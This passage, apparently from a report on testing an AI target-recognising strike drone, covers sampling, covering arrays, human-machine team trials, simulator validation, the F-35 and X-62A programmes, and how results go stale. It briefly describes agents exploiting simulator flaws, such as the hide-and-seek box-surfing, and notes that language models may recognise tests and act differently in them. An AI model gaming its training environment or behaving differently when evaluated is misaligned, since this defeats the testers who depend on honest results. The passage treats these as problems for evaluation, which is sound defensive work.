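The drone failed on 14 of the 40 flights, or 35 per cent. This figure depends on the test plan as much as on the drone, because more flights in snow would have raised it. To estimate the failure rate in service, the army can weight each condition by its share of real missions, a correction called importance weighting:

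$$\text{failure rate in service} \approx \sum_j w_j\,\frac{k_j}{n_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the share of missions flown in condition $j$, and $k_j$ is the number of failures in $n_j$ test flights. The same flights give 6 per cent with the expected shares and 27 per cent with the winter shares.

The correction therefore works only if the army knows how common each condition will be, and the enemy can change that. More enemy crews will use netting once they learn that it defeats the drone. For netting and decoys, the army would do better to plan around the 60 per cent than around a weighted average.

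Even if the mission shares are right, the estimated failure rate may be inaccurate. After ten clear-weather flights without a failure, the true failure rate in clear weather could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and the army expects 80 per cent of its missions to be in clear weather. The estimate also depends on testers choosing flights at random within each condition. If soldiers rearrange the netting until the recogniser loses the tank, their results will overstate the failure rate even for netted tanks in snow.

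A search can still reveal a rare fault that the army needs to know about. The Department of Defense notes that a model's worst behaviour sometimes occurs in conditions so rare that the risk is tolerable, and sometimes just when the mission depends on the model.

### Ranking what could go wrong

Before planning any flights, the army can list possible faults and multiply its rough guess at the chance of each by what the fault would cost. A 30 per cent chance that the recogniser fails in snow, wasting €6 million, gives an expected loss of €1.8 million. A 20 per cent chance of a faulty battery gauge, wasting €200,000, gives €40,000. Even if both guesses were wrong by a factor of three, testing in snow would still come first.

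The army should list wrongful strikes separately from failures that only waste drones. If it put a price on a farmer's life and added that to the cost of wasted drones, it could end up skipping the test of whether the system mistakes tractors for targets because other tests would save enough drones to outweigh the deaths.

The supplier's incentives can also help the army decide what to test first. The Department of Defense describes a hypothetical chemical-agent detector whose contract rewards a high chance of detecting an attack. The developer therefore penalises missed attacks heavily in training, which may cause so many false alarms that the detector is unusable. If the small army's contract pays for tanks found, the army should expect the recogniser to mark too many tractors as tanks, and test for that early. Developers can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other,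 so the army should ask for results at several settings before it picks one.

### Testing on the ground first

Testing on recorded images is the cheapest way to find out which flights are worth making. A camera team can mount the strike drone's camera on a cheap commercial drone, film the army's own vehicles from likely approach angles, and run the recordings through the recogniser. If the recogniser cannot find a lorry in these recordings, the army does not need to use up a €40,000 drone to confirm the failure.

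Replaying a recording tests recognition but not guidance, because the recording continues along its original path whatever the system marks. In a real attack, a mistaken mark makes the drone turn, which changes what the camera sees next.

The army should sort its withheld images by terrain, weather and type of decoy before it calculates any scores. Suppose the recogniser finds 97 per cent of tanks in 700 pictures of summer farmland, 85 per cent in 200 pictures of tree lines, and 40 per cent in 100 pictures of snow. The overall score of 89 per cent hides the poor performance in snow. Sorting also shows which conditions have no pictures.

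Tests on images from new places matter most. R&D World reported on an image detector that found 85 per cent of the objects in its ordinary test but only 14 per cent in images from outside the original collection. Its precision, the share of its marks that were real objects, fell only from 94 to 80 per cent, so a user who checked only those marks could easily have missed how many more objects it was failing to find.

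### Choosing combinations

Some faults appear only when two conditions occur together. The recogniser may detect a tank under netting, or one in low sun, but miss a netted tank when the sun is low. Six factors with three levels each (three vehicles, three backgrounds, three kinds of weather and so on) have $3^6 = 729$ combinations, far too many to test in flight.

Pairwise testing covers every pair of levels at least once without covering every combination. Each flight tests many pairs at the same time, so the number of flights falls sharply. Here is a complete plan for four factors, which have 81 combinations:

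| Flight | Vehicle | Background | Concealment | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tank | Field | None | Noon |
| 2 | Tank | Tree line | Netting | Low sun |
| 3 | Tank | Village edge | Branches | Overcast |
| 4 | Carrier | Field | Netting | Overcast |
| 5 | Carrier | Tree line | Branches | Noon |
| 6 | Carrier | Village edge | None | Low sun |
| 7 | Lorry | Field | Branches | Low sun |
| 8 | Lorry | Tree line | None | Overcast |
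| 9 | Lorry | Village edge | Netting | Noon |

Any two columns contain all nine pairs of levels. Six factors with three levels each have 135 such pairs, and 12 flights can cover them all, whereas testing every combination would take 729 flights.

Mathematicians call such a plan a covering array. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) reports that, for six factors with three levels each, the smallest plan covering every combination of levels for any three factors has 33 rows. The small army could fly all 33 and have seven flights left over. The paper also cites analyses of failure reports in which most software failures came from combinations of at most four to six inputs, so a pairwise plan will miss some faults.

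Engineers already apply the method to machine learning. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates machine-learning systems to study their long-term fairness, varies ten settings with two possible values each. It covers every pairing of values between any two settings with 12 configurations, instead of running all 1,024. Hiess and Kampel's formula for two-value settings gives a minimum of six, so a planner short of test flights should check whether a smaller plan exists. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) wrote a tutorial for the US standards agency NIST that an undergraduate can follow, and NIST offers free software that generates the plans.

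Some combinations are impossible, such as snow in July, so the planner has to exclude them and find other flights for the pairs they covered. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) notes that testers often put tests in order when they can run only part of a plan. An army that might lose access to its test range early should start with the flights that cover the most new pairs.

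A pairwise plan can reveal a fault, but it gives little evidence of how often the fault occurs. With 12 flights, each pair appears only once or twice. If the drone fails half the time on a netted tank in low sun, a single flight has an even chance of missing the problem.

Designed experiments address a different need, which is to measure how much each factor matters. The tester changes several factors together in a balanced pattern and compares averages. It helps to record something finer than hit or miss, such as the distance at which the recogniser first finds the tank:

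| | Noon | Low sun |
|---|---|---|
| No netting | 1,800 m | 1,500 m |
| Netting | 1,400 m | 500 m |

A tester who changed one factor at a time would never fly the bottom-right combination, low sun with netting. Low sun alone reduces the distance by 300 metres and netting alone by 400, so the tester would predict 1,100 metres for both together. The real figure is 500. Statisticians call this extra loss an interaction. The army would need to repeat the flights to be sure that it was not due to chance.

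Balanced patterns also need fewer flights for the same precision. With three two-level factors and eight flights, each combination gets one flight, and the army can measure each factor's effect by comparing four flights with the other four. If it instead split the eight flights evenly between a baseline and three single changes, it would measure each effect by comparing two flights with two. It would need 16 flights to measure each effect as precisely as the balanced pattern does.

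### The gaps between test points

A serious objection to these plans is that the erratic behaviour of learned models makes it difficult to interpolate between test points or extrapolate beyond them, as the Department of Defense warns in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. A recogniser that finds a tank at 500 and 1,500 metres may still lose it at 900. A table of averages could lead the army to assume, wrongly, that performance changes smoothly with distance.

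The objection applies most strongly to designed experiments, because their conclusions usually rest on a fitted curve or a sum of effects. It also weakens pairwise plans, since a recogniser that succeeds with one netted tank may still fail with a slightly different net. It matters much less for estimates from random sampling, because the confidence bounds in the last chapter hold however erratic the recogniser is from one picture to the next, provided the test flights are like the missions and independent of each other. An army that doubts its model is smooth should therefore pick distances, angles and times of day at random within each condition, instead of reusing the same convenient ones.

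The army can also check the gaps between its flights directly. According to the Department of Defense, most methods for measuring a model's robustness compare its outputs for representative inputs with its outputs for slightly altered versions. An engineer could take 200 recorded approaches, shift, blur or darken each one in 50 small ways, and run the model on the resulting 10,000 recordings. If the label flips often, the army should not interpolate between its flights. The National Academies point out that most models are deterministic and that the variation comes from noise in sensors and surroundings, so the noise in the altered recordings should resemble what the real camera produces. Even then, stable labels on a computer would not prove that the model will behave as smoothly in the air.

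### Nets, decoys and jamming

Soldiers can badly reduce a recogniser's accuracy without knowing any machine learning. The army could give a few of them netting, branches, mud, plywood and a small stove to imitate a hot engine, and ask them to hide a real lorry or build a false tank. They can try dozens of ideas in a day in front of a camera on a mast, and the army can then test only the best few in flight.

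Testing with false targets deserves as much effort as testing with hidden ones. C4ISRNET reported that in the US Army's first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020, an algorithm picked out an inflatable tank in satellite imagery and the system passed the data to a Marine missile unit. The inflatable was a convenient target for an exercise, but in a war it would have drawn a missile away from a real tank. A small army that uses inflatables as targets should not count every detection as a success, and it also needs trials with real and false tanks side by side.

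Jamming usually requires permission from the radio regulator and perhaps from neighbouring countries. If the army cannot get permission, engineers can switch off the drone's radio link or satellite navigation at a chosen point in the flight. This shows whether the drone continues, turns back or crashes when it loses a signal completely. It does not show how the drone responds when a jammer feeds it a weak or false signal. The army would need a shielded room or a licensed range to test that.

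Safety rules written for crewed aircraft may forbid some of these trials unnecessarily. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a think-tank study of Pentagon testing, recommends adapting the rules to uncrewed systems, whose failures pose a different risk to human life. On an empty range with an inert warhead, the army can let a drone fail in ways that would be unacceptable with a pilot aboard.

### People, machines and both together

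Testing the recogniser alone does not show what an operator will do with its marks. The National Academies concluded that designers, testers and operators need to work together much more closely and continuously on AI testing than on traditional testing. Operators may also notice faults that the test planners did not anticipate. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps who saw an algorithm get worse as the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it. The corps ran its software through 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback, timed to match its regular exercises.

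That corps also ran the evaluations in which Maven scored 60 per cent and the analysts 84 per cent. The figures come from a February 2024 Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson, so they may not reflect Maven's accuracy today. Kane and Chaudhry, who repeated them in August 2026, do not give the number of images, the mix of objects or the time allowed, so another army could not use the figures as a benchmark.

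CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that by all accounts Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the 2023 and 2024 exercises. The most striking public measure it cites, taken from Probasco, is that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than 2,000. This comparison measures efficiency, not how many targets the software labelled correctly.

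Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how useful a machine is to a person. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's later book on Maven, recounts that more than half of the system's early detections were wrong. Yet during a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

The army also has to test the soldiers and the recogniser as a team, because it can't work out from their separate scores how many tanks they will find together. Suppose soldiers find 84 of 100 tanks in a set of pictures and the recogniser finds 60. If their misses are unrelated, they find about 94 between them. If the recogniser finds only tanks that the soldiers would have found anyway, the total stays at 84. And if the soldiers stop looking at pictures that the recogniser leaves unmarked, the total could fall to 60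 or below.

To find out, the army can divide 300 withheld images into two matched sets. Half the soldiers view set A with the recogniser's marks and set B without them, and the other half do the reverse. Every image then has a score for the machine, for people and for the team, and no soldier sees the same picture twice. The sets should include tractors, fake tanks and empty fields, because otherwise a soldier could get a perfect score by marking everything.

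The pace must also be realistic. An officer in Manson's book, quoted by Kraus, described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kane and Chaudhry call for experiments that measure how closely operators check a machine's output at the pace of real operations. The small army could run its test once without time pressure and once with a few seconds per picture, and count how many of the recogniser's mistakes the soldiers approve each time.

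### What a trial is worth

An army that pays for a trial is buying a chance to change its mind. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the drone has a defect that would waste €6 million of the €12 million purchase. A ten-round trial uses up ten drones, worth €400,000, and catches the defect nine times in ten. Its expected value is

$$0.30\times 0.90\times \text{€6 million}=\text{€1.62 million}$$

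before repair costs. After paying for the drones, the army is €1.22 million better off on average. If it also has to pay €1 million to repair the defect, each successful catch saves €5 million instead of €6 million, and the net gain falls to €950,000. Without repair costs, the trial pays for itself as long as the chance of a defect is above about 7 per cent.

Ten rounds may be more than the army needs. If the defect wastes half the money by making half the drones miss, ten rounds in conditions that trigger it would produce at least one miss 99.9 per cent of the time. The one-in-ten chance that the trial fails to find the defect must then come almost entirely from testing in the wrong conditions, such as flying in summer when the fault appears in snow. Five rounds would catch the defect 87 per cent of the time and leave a net gain of €1.37 million, more than ten rounds would. The army could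 use the other five in different weather.

A trial may not be worth running if it delays fielding. If the trial holds up the drones for three months, and each month without them costs the army €500,000 in equipment they would have saved, the delay costs €1.5 million. That exceeds the trial's €1.22 million gain, so on these figures the army should field the drones without the trial. The trial would break even at a loss of about €407,000 a month. The monthly loss may be close to zero in peacetime, but in a war it could be far higher and include soldiers' lives. The army can shorten the delay by testing the first batch while the factory builds the rest.

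The trial is also worth nothing in this calculation if no result would change what the army does. That could happen if ministers have already promised the drones to the front and the contract does not allow the army to reject them or demand repairs. The calculation leaves out harm to civilians, so it cannot justify skipping the tests for wrongful strikes.

### Spending the 40 flights

Showing 90 per cent reliability under the zero-failure rule would take 29 flights, leaving 11 for everything else. A more even split would suit the small army better. It should search for failures first, because any repair changes the drone and makes any earlier reliability estimate out of date.

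| Order | Flights | Use | What happens to the drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Pairwise plan for six factors, divided between two seasons | Most break off before impact and return |
| 2 | 4 | The soldiers' best nets and decoys, and a lost radio link | Most return |
| 3 | 4 | Reserve for repeating unexplained failures and checking repairs | Depends on the failure |
| 4 | 20 | Missions drawn at random from the expected mix, with ordinary operators and a frozen model | All fly to impact, five with live warheads |

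The 12 pairwise flights test each level of each factor about four times. If snow makes half the drones miss, four flights in snow have a 94 per cent chance of producing at least one miss, and the same 12 flights also test the other five factors. If several drones fail at this stage, the army can stop, send the drone back to the supplier and keep the remaining flights for the corrected version.

Using flights to search for faults weakens the claim an army can make about reliability. Twenty flights without a failure show at least 86 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence, or about 84 per cent if the army flies twice a day and results from the same day are moderately correlated. One failure would lower the 86 per cent to 78. For a cheap drone, the search is usually still worthwhile. If failures are independent, at least one of two drones sent at a target will hit it 98 per cent of the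 time when each is 86 per cent reliable, and 99 per cent of the time when each is 90 per cent reliable. By contrast, an undiscovered fault in snow could halve the hits all winter. An army whose parliament insists on proof of 90 per cent reliability would have to choose the 29 flights and rely more on ground tests to find faults.

Testing five live warheads can reveal a gross fault, though five are too few to estimate the warhead's reliability. If seven warheads in ten failed, as in the US Navy's first drop tests of its torpedo exploder, the chance that all five would work is about one in 400.

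The army should also park an old tractor or van within the camera's view on every flight, at little extra cost. It would then have 40 encounters with civilian vehicles instead of a handful. Even if the drone ignored all 40, the army could only rule out a wrongful-strike rate above about 7 per cent, so most of the evidence on tractors would still have to come from images.

The army should ask the supplier for all remaining changes before the last 20 flights. If the supplier changed the recogniser after flight 25, the army would have too few flights with either version to make a sound estimate.

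## How far can simulation replace live trials?

Once engineers have built a simulator, each extra simulated flight costs almost nothing, so an army with only 40 live flights will want to add thousands of simulated ones. Richer militaries depend on simulation too. The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) considers live weapons testing in every combat scenario infeasible. But DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for testers to validate simulations "rigorously and continuously" and to compare their predictions statistically with physical tests. That comparison requires live flights, so simulation cannot replace them entirely.

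### Four kinds of simulation

Replay is the cheapest kind of simulation, and the small army already plans to use it before flying. But the recording won't change when the drone turns.

A software simulation responds to the drone's steering. A computer draws what the camera would see, passes the picture to the recogniser, works out how the drone would steer, and draws the next picture from the new position. An army does not have to write all the software itself. Selmonaj and Schneider (2025), in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, connected learned fighter pilots to VR-Forces, a widely used defence simulation tool, so people could fly against them in real time. Schneider works for armasuisse, Switzerland's defence procurement agency. The small army could start from a similar tool, but it would still have to add its own drone, camera, countryside and enemy vehicles.

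In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers feed simulated signals to real equipment. They could put the drone's camera in front of a screen, or send video straight to its processor. This would show whether the processor overheats or runs the recogniser too slowly, which a test on a workstation would not.

Radio and radar signals are harder to imitate than video. One American laboratory, which prepares data files for the F-35 fighter's sensors, feeds simulated radar signals to the aircraft's electronics. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal year 2017, the Pentagon budgeted $45 million for upgrades in 2014 and 2015, but the programme office failed to start the contracts. The laboratory later ordered 16 new signal generators, but these would still be too few to simulate a dense modern air defence.

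Testers can also mix live and virtual elements. The Pentagon's Open-Air Battle Shaping system links real aircraft and ground systems with modelled weapons, so a computer can calculate during the exercise whether a simulated missile would have hit. The small army could add a virtual tank to the camera picture while its drone flies over an empty field. It would still have to pay for the flight, but not for a tank. Even the United States wants more of this equipment. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more weapon models and a credible synthetic range for testing autonomous systems.

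The table estimates roughly what each kind would require for the 300-drone purchase.

| Kind | To build | To keep current | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | A cheap drone, the right camera, and a few weeks' work for a camera team and an engineer | Film again when seasons, vehicles or camouflage change | The recording does not respond to the drone |
| Software simulation | Several engineers for a year or more, even with a commercial tool | A small permanent team to update the drone, terrain and enemy | Leaves out whatever nobody modelled |
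| Hardware in the loop | One drone's electronics, a test bench and a source of images or radio signals | New electronics for each version of the drone | Only as realistic as the signals |
| Mixed live and virtual | A range, instrumented drones and software for the missing parts | Range time, plus updates to the software | The virtual parts may be wrong |

### Validating a simulator for a stated use

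Validating a simulator means checking it against real measurements for a stated use. A simulator that correctly predicts how far the drone can fly on one battery may be useless for predicting whether the drone will find a tank in snow. The army therefore has to validate the simulated battery, camera and vehicles separately, then check that they work together. After validation, a responsible official may accredit the simulator, which means accepting it for a particular purpose.

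POGO's *The F-35* describes the basic method for checking a simulator against live flights. A pilot flies a real mission against radars on a range while instruments record what the aircraft detects and does. Engineers then recreate the mission in the simulator and compare the two records. They repeat this for many missions, which can take years for a fighter.

The small army can do the same on a smaller scale by rerunning each of its test flights in simulation. It needs to record the light, the wind, the flight path and every vehicle's position during the flight. This takes little effort if someone plans for it beforehand, but the details may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

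Comparing only the average hit rates is not enough. Suppose that 40 live flights produce 34 hits, and that two simulators each also produce 34 hits when engineers rerun those flights:

| Result of the same flight | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit live, hit in simulation | 33 | 28 |
| Hit live, missed in simulation | 1 | 6 |
| Missed live, hit in simulation | 1 | 6 |
| Missed live, missed in simulation | 5 | 0 |

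Both simulators reproduce the 85 per cent hit rate exactly. But if the army used simulator B to look for dangerous conditions, it would miss the drone's six real problems and spend its money on six that do not exist.

With few flights, even the averages can agree by luck. If a simulator predicts a hit rate of 90 per cent and the true rate is 75 per cent, ten live flights still have a 24 per cent chance of producing nine or more hits.

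It helps to compare finer measurements, such as the flight path and the distance at which the recogniser first finds the tank. In the earlier example of netting and low sun, a simulator that added the two effects would match the live flights in three of the four conditions but be wrong by 600 metres in the worst, where both are present.

### Where simulators go wrong

Simulated pictures are often too clean. A real camera adds noise, glare and blur, and its lens may have dew or mud on it. An infrared camera detects heat, so engineers would have to model how quickly an engine cools and how the ground looks after rain. A person may not notice these differences, but they can change the recogniser's scores.

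Even an accurate model goes out of date. The F-35's cockpit display used an old model to show pilots whether a guided bomb could reach its target, while the bomb made its own calculation. DOT&E reports that the two results differed at the moment of release in 7 of 17 trials. The display consistently showed a longer range than the bomb calculated.

Simulators also tend to leave out clutter, meaning everything in the scene that is not a target. A simulated field with one tank is an easy test. Real farmland has hedges, wrecks, water tanks and farm machinery, and to simulate it somebody has to build each object and decide how often it appears. The team would probably model the objects it expects to cause confusion, but the recogniser may confuse a tank with something nobody considered.

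Enemy equipment and tactics are even harder to simulate, because they may never have been measured. DOT&E reports that rival powers develop weapons faster than the United States develops validated, high-fidelity models. Recent electronic-warfare programmes for US Navy ships had only two threat models for operational testing, both validated by the intelligence agencies. A small army may have no measurements of a new kind of camouflage and would then have to guess how to simulate it. It could at least run the simulation with several guesses and report how much the result changes.

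People are also difficult to model. *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (2023) says that simulating a pilot's behaviour in every phase of combat is one of the field's main challenges. It proposes training a simulated pilot by reinforcement learning, partly through fights against copies of itself, in the hope that it discovers new tactics. Such a pilot could give testers a more demanding opponent than a scripted one. But it learns what works in the simulator, and a real enemy may be more cautious, follow a different doctrine or panic. For the drone, the army could avoid part of this problem by having real operators control the simulation.

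### When a model learns the simulator's flaws

Errors in a simulator do more damage when a model has also trained in it, because training reinforces any behavior that raises the score, including behavior that exploits a flaw in the simulator. In a hide-and-seek experiment that OpenAI published in 2019, simulated players learned to climb onto boxes and ride them to the other side's shelter. They could do this because the simulator let players push themselves along when they were not touching the ground. The researchers had not intended this, and it would not work with real boxes.

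The same thing can happen less visibly in a target recogniser. Suppose the supplier's software draws every tank with slightly sharper edges than the background. A network trained on those pictures may learn to identify tanks by their sharp edges. If the army then tests it on new pictures from the same software, it will score well even with new tanks in new places, because the edges are still sharp. Withholding the test pictures from the supplier does not help, because the software puts the same flaw in all of them.

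Choosing between models makes this worse. Suppose a supplier trains 20 versions of the recogniser and submits the one with the best simulator score. Suppose also that the versions' real hit rates have a standard deviation of three percentage points, that their gains from the simulator's flaws vary independently by the same amount, and that both follow a bell curve. On average, the winner will score about eight points above the typical version in the simulator, but only about four points above it in the air. Running the winner through the simulator again would not reveal the difference, because the same flaws would raise its score again.

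The army should therefore test with a simulator that the supplier did not use for training, and keep a set of real images as a further check. A second simulator is only partly independent, because separate teams can make the same simplification, just as separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. Suppliers can also randomly vary the simulated light, textures and camera noise during training so that a network gains less by relying on any one of them, but this does not help with features that nobody thought to vary.

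Language models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them, so a scripted headquarters exercise may not show what an agent built on such a model would do in the field.

### Adding simulated flights to live ones

If a simulator predicts live results reasonably well, the army can use it to sharpen the estimate from its live flights. Statisticians call the method a control variate. The army draws its live flights at random from the expected mix of missions, and reruns each one in the simulator to get a pair of results. It then runs thousands of extra simulated flights from the same mix. If the paired simulations did worse than the extra ones, the live flights probably happened to fall in hard conditions, so the army adjusts the live average upwards:

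$$\text{estimate} = \bar{Y} - \beta\,(\bar{X} - \bar{X}_{\text{extra}}) \qquad\qquad \beta = \rho\,\frac{s_Y}{s_X}$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the live average, $\bar X$ is the average of the paired simulations, and $\bar X_{\text{extra}}$ is the average of the extra simulations. The correlation $\rho$ measures how well the simulated result of a flight predicts the live one. The standard deviations of the live and simulated results are $s_Y$ and $s_X$.

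Simulator A's results correlate with the live results at 0.80. The live flights and their simulated reruns both had a hit rate of 85 per cent. If 10,000 extra simulations give 90 per cent, the test conditions were harder than average, and the estimate becomes $85 - 0.8 \times (85 - 90) = 89$ per cent. Its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty due to chance, falls from 5.6 to 3.4 percentage points.

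The variance, which is the square of the standard error, falls by a factor of $1-\rho^2$:

$$\text{variance} \approx \frac{s_Y^2}{n}\,(1-\rho^2) \qquad\qquad \text{equivalent live flights} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

This is because $\rho^2$ is the share of the variation in live results that the simulator can predict. The extra simulations average out almost all of that share, so the live flights only have to average out the rest.

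| Correlation between live and simulated results | 40 live flights are worth | 20 live flights are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 44 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 53 | 27 |
| 0.8 | 111 | 56 |
| 0.9 | 211 | 105 |

The right-hand column applies to the plan in the last chapter, because only the plan's final 20 flights are random missions. At a correlation of 0.5, the army would have to build and maintain a simulator to gain the equivalent of only seven flights, worth €280,000 in drones. At 0.8, it would gain the equivalent of 36 flights, worth €1.4 million.

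These figures hold only if the live flights are independent of each other and come from the same mix of missions as the simulations. Each rerun must also reproduce the conditions of its live flight, and the drone and simulator must stay fixed throughout. If engineers adjust the simulator until it matches the 40 flights, the correlation will look higher than it would on new flights, so they should use earlier flights to adjust it.

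The army also has to estimate the correlation from the same flights. With 40 pairs and a measured correlation of 0.8, the true value could easily be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.89, so the 40 flights could be as informative as anywhere from 70 to 190 flights. These ranges are rough because the usual formula assumes measurements that follow a bell curve, and the flights are recorded as hits and misses.

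If every live flight succeeds, the method cannot improve the estimate of the hit rate. The live results do not vary, so they have no measurable correlation with the simulated results, and the lower confidence bound from 40 successful flights stays at 92.8 per cent. The army could still use the method to improve its estimate of something that varies between successful flights, such as the distance at which the recogniser finds the tank.

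The method also cannot reveal a fault that is missing from the simulator. Suppose dew forms on the lens on 3 per cent of missions and always makes the drone miss, but the simulated camera has no lens. None of the 10,000 simulated flights will show the fault, and there is a 30 per cent chance that none of the 40 live flights will either. In that case, the army would get a precise estimate that leaves out the dew.

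An army should therefore not treat "worth 111 flights" as equal to 111 real flights. A fault that occurs once in 100 flights has a 67 per cent chance of appearing in 111 real flights. With 40 real flights and simulations that lack the fault, the chance is only 33 per cent.

### The F-35's simulator

The Joint Simulation Environment, built to finish the F-35's initial operational tests, shows how expensive a full battle simulator can be. It runs the aircraft's own mission software alongside models of other weapons and modern enemy defences. Pilots use it to fly missions that the Pentagon cannot stage on a range.

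The project began under another name in 2001, when contractors started work on a simulator. The Pentagon added $250 million for it after a restructuring in 2010, but by August 2015 the contractors had made so little progress that the Pentagon moved the work to the navy. POGO wrote that the project was starting again from scratch. The $250 million alone was roughly twenty times the price of the small army's 300 drones.

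The F-35's replacement simulator was originally due in 2017, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability*. That year the F-35 programme deleted some flight tests to save time, including some that DOT&E said engineers needed to validate the simulator. Defense News' *F-35 production decision won’t come until end of fiscal 2023* reported that engineers also had to validate 88 packages of components before they could validate the whole simulator, and that about half were complete at the time.

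GAO's 2022 audit, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, counted 54 deficiencies in the simulator that were still open in December 2021. The programme had decided it must fix 32 of them before testing, and officials warned that they might find more while checking the repairs. Live weapons trials had finished in June 2021, so the simulator was delaying the end of testing while production continued. GAO estimated that if the decision on full-rate production came in 2023, about 1,115 F-35s, a third of the planned total, would be delivered before testing ended.

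On 1 September 2023 the programme's executive committee accredited the simulator "with limitations" for the initial operational tests. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal year 2023, the simulator still fell short of its requirements in 65 respects, including its models of the F-35, the battlefield and other weapons. DOT&E reviewed the workarounds and judged the tests would be adequate. Pilots then flew all 64 trials within the month. Eleven tested defence against enemy aircraft, 22 tested defence against cruise missiles, and 31 combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences.

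Those trials produced evidence that the Pentagon could not get elsewhere, because they used modern threats that its open-air ranges lacked. The results informed the decision to approve full-rate production in March 2024, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024). But DOT&E's report on the trials is classified, so outsiders cannot judge how much the 65 deficiencies mattered.

The accreditation covered those initial tests, and the Pentagon has had to repeat much of the work for newer software. The next version to be tested first flew in December 2021. Engineers began adding a model of it in August 2024 and planned to complete the model's accreditation at the first site in early fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* reports that the programme plans to fund only two more releases of the aircraft model under the initial contract for the current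 upgrade, and recommends a release for every new set of capabilities.

The US Air Force also requested $46.5 million for its own part of the simulator in fiscal year 2026, according to HigherGov's *Joint Simulation Environment*, a commercial copy of the budget data. The money would buy cockpits, software and simulated opponents for training as well as testing.

A small army has little reason to copy this simulator. It made sense for a programme of more than 2,000 fighters facing air defences that the Pentagon could not reproduce on a range. The drone's hardest task is recognising vehicles from a few hundred metres away, and the army can study much of that with a camera, a lorry and some netting.

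### Learned pilots in a real F-16

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified so that software can fly it. It is a closer comparison with the drone because engineers trained its AI pilots in simulators before putting them in a real aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the agency's air combat programme went from simulated dogfights to live flight in less than three years. Its developers loaded their software into the aircraft in early December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory flew agents from a separate programme that month, and The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December.

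The first flights used a real aircraft, but its opponents and weapons were virtual. In a statement quoted by ADBR, an Australian defence magazine, DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, said that the team had no major problems but met "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said was to be expected. He did not say in the quoted remarks what the differences were or how large.

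The Air Force Research Laboratory says its team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours. It credits the aircraft's safety trip system, which let the team change agents without airworthiness or safety problems. The teams went from installing the first agents to a dogfight against a human pilot in less than a year. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

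That figure shows that the software changed over the course of the 21 flights, so testers could not pool them into one estimate of reliability. It does not measure the gap between the simulator and the aircraft, because engineers also change software to add functions and connect components.

The flights against a human pilot also had strict limits. Shield AI, which supplied agents, describes attacking and defensive manoeuvres against a crewed F-16 in *Autonomy for the World*. The teams stopped any engagement that broke limits such as a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. These limits were sensible with people on board, but they meant the flights provided little evidence of how the agents would fight close to the ground.

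In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced tests of a learned missile-evasion system on the X-62A. The company said that more than 100 test points demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer", meaning that what the system had learned in simulation also worked in the air. The statement quoted by The Aviationist includes the number of test points but not how closely the live results matched the simulated ones. A buyer who hears a similar claim should ask for the simulated and live results for each test point, including the failures.

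The X-62A programme has provided better evidence about flight control than about perception. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a US test pilot, points out that the aircraft's work did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. Engineers have studied the F-16's flight for decades and can model it well. The small army's drone has to find a hidden tank with a cheap camera, a task that is much harder to simulate. Success on the X-62A is therefore weak evidence that the drone's recogniser will work as well in the air as it did in the simulator.

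## How long does a test result stay valid when the system changes?

A test result stays useful as long as the drone, its surroundings and the enemy remain close enough to those in the trial. Suppose the small army approves the drone after 40 flights without a failure, and a month later the supplier sends an improved recogniser. The army has flown only the old one, so its 40 results support the new version only as far as the two behave alike.

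### How evidence goes out of date

Retraining is the most obvious change that can make a test result out of date, because it can alter every parameter in the recogniser. A new part can also change the drone's behaviour while the parameters stay the same. A different camera lens changes the pictures, and even a new software library can matter. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, explain that computers round off numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The same language model can therefore give different answers on different hardware or software, even with its random settings turned off. They cite work in which changes that in theory should not have reduced accuracy moved the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9 per cent. The effect is probably smaller for an image recogniser,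 which produces one set of scores instead of a long chain of words, but a tank that scored just above the threshold could still drop below it.

The enemy can make a drone's test results out of date even if nobody modifies the drone. If enemy crews start welding cages onto their tanks, trials on uncaged tanks become less useful for predicting how the drone will perform in the next battle. The Department of Defense requires test strategies to list the measurements that testers will have to repeat after fielding because of new sensors, new data feeds and a fast-changing threat.

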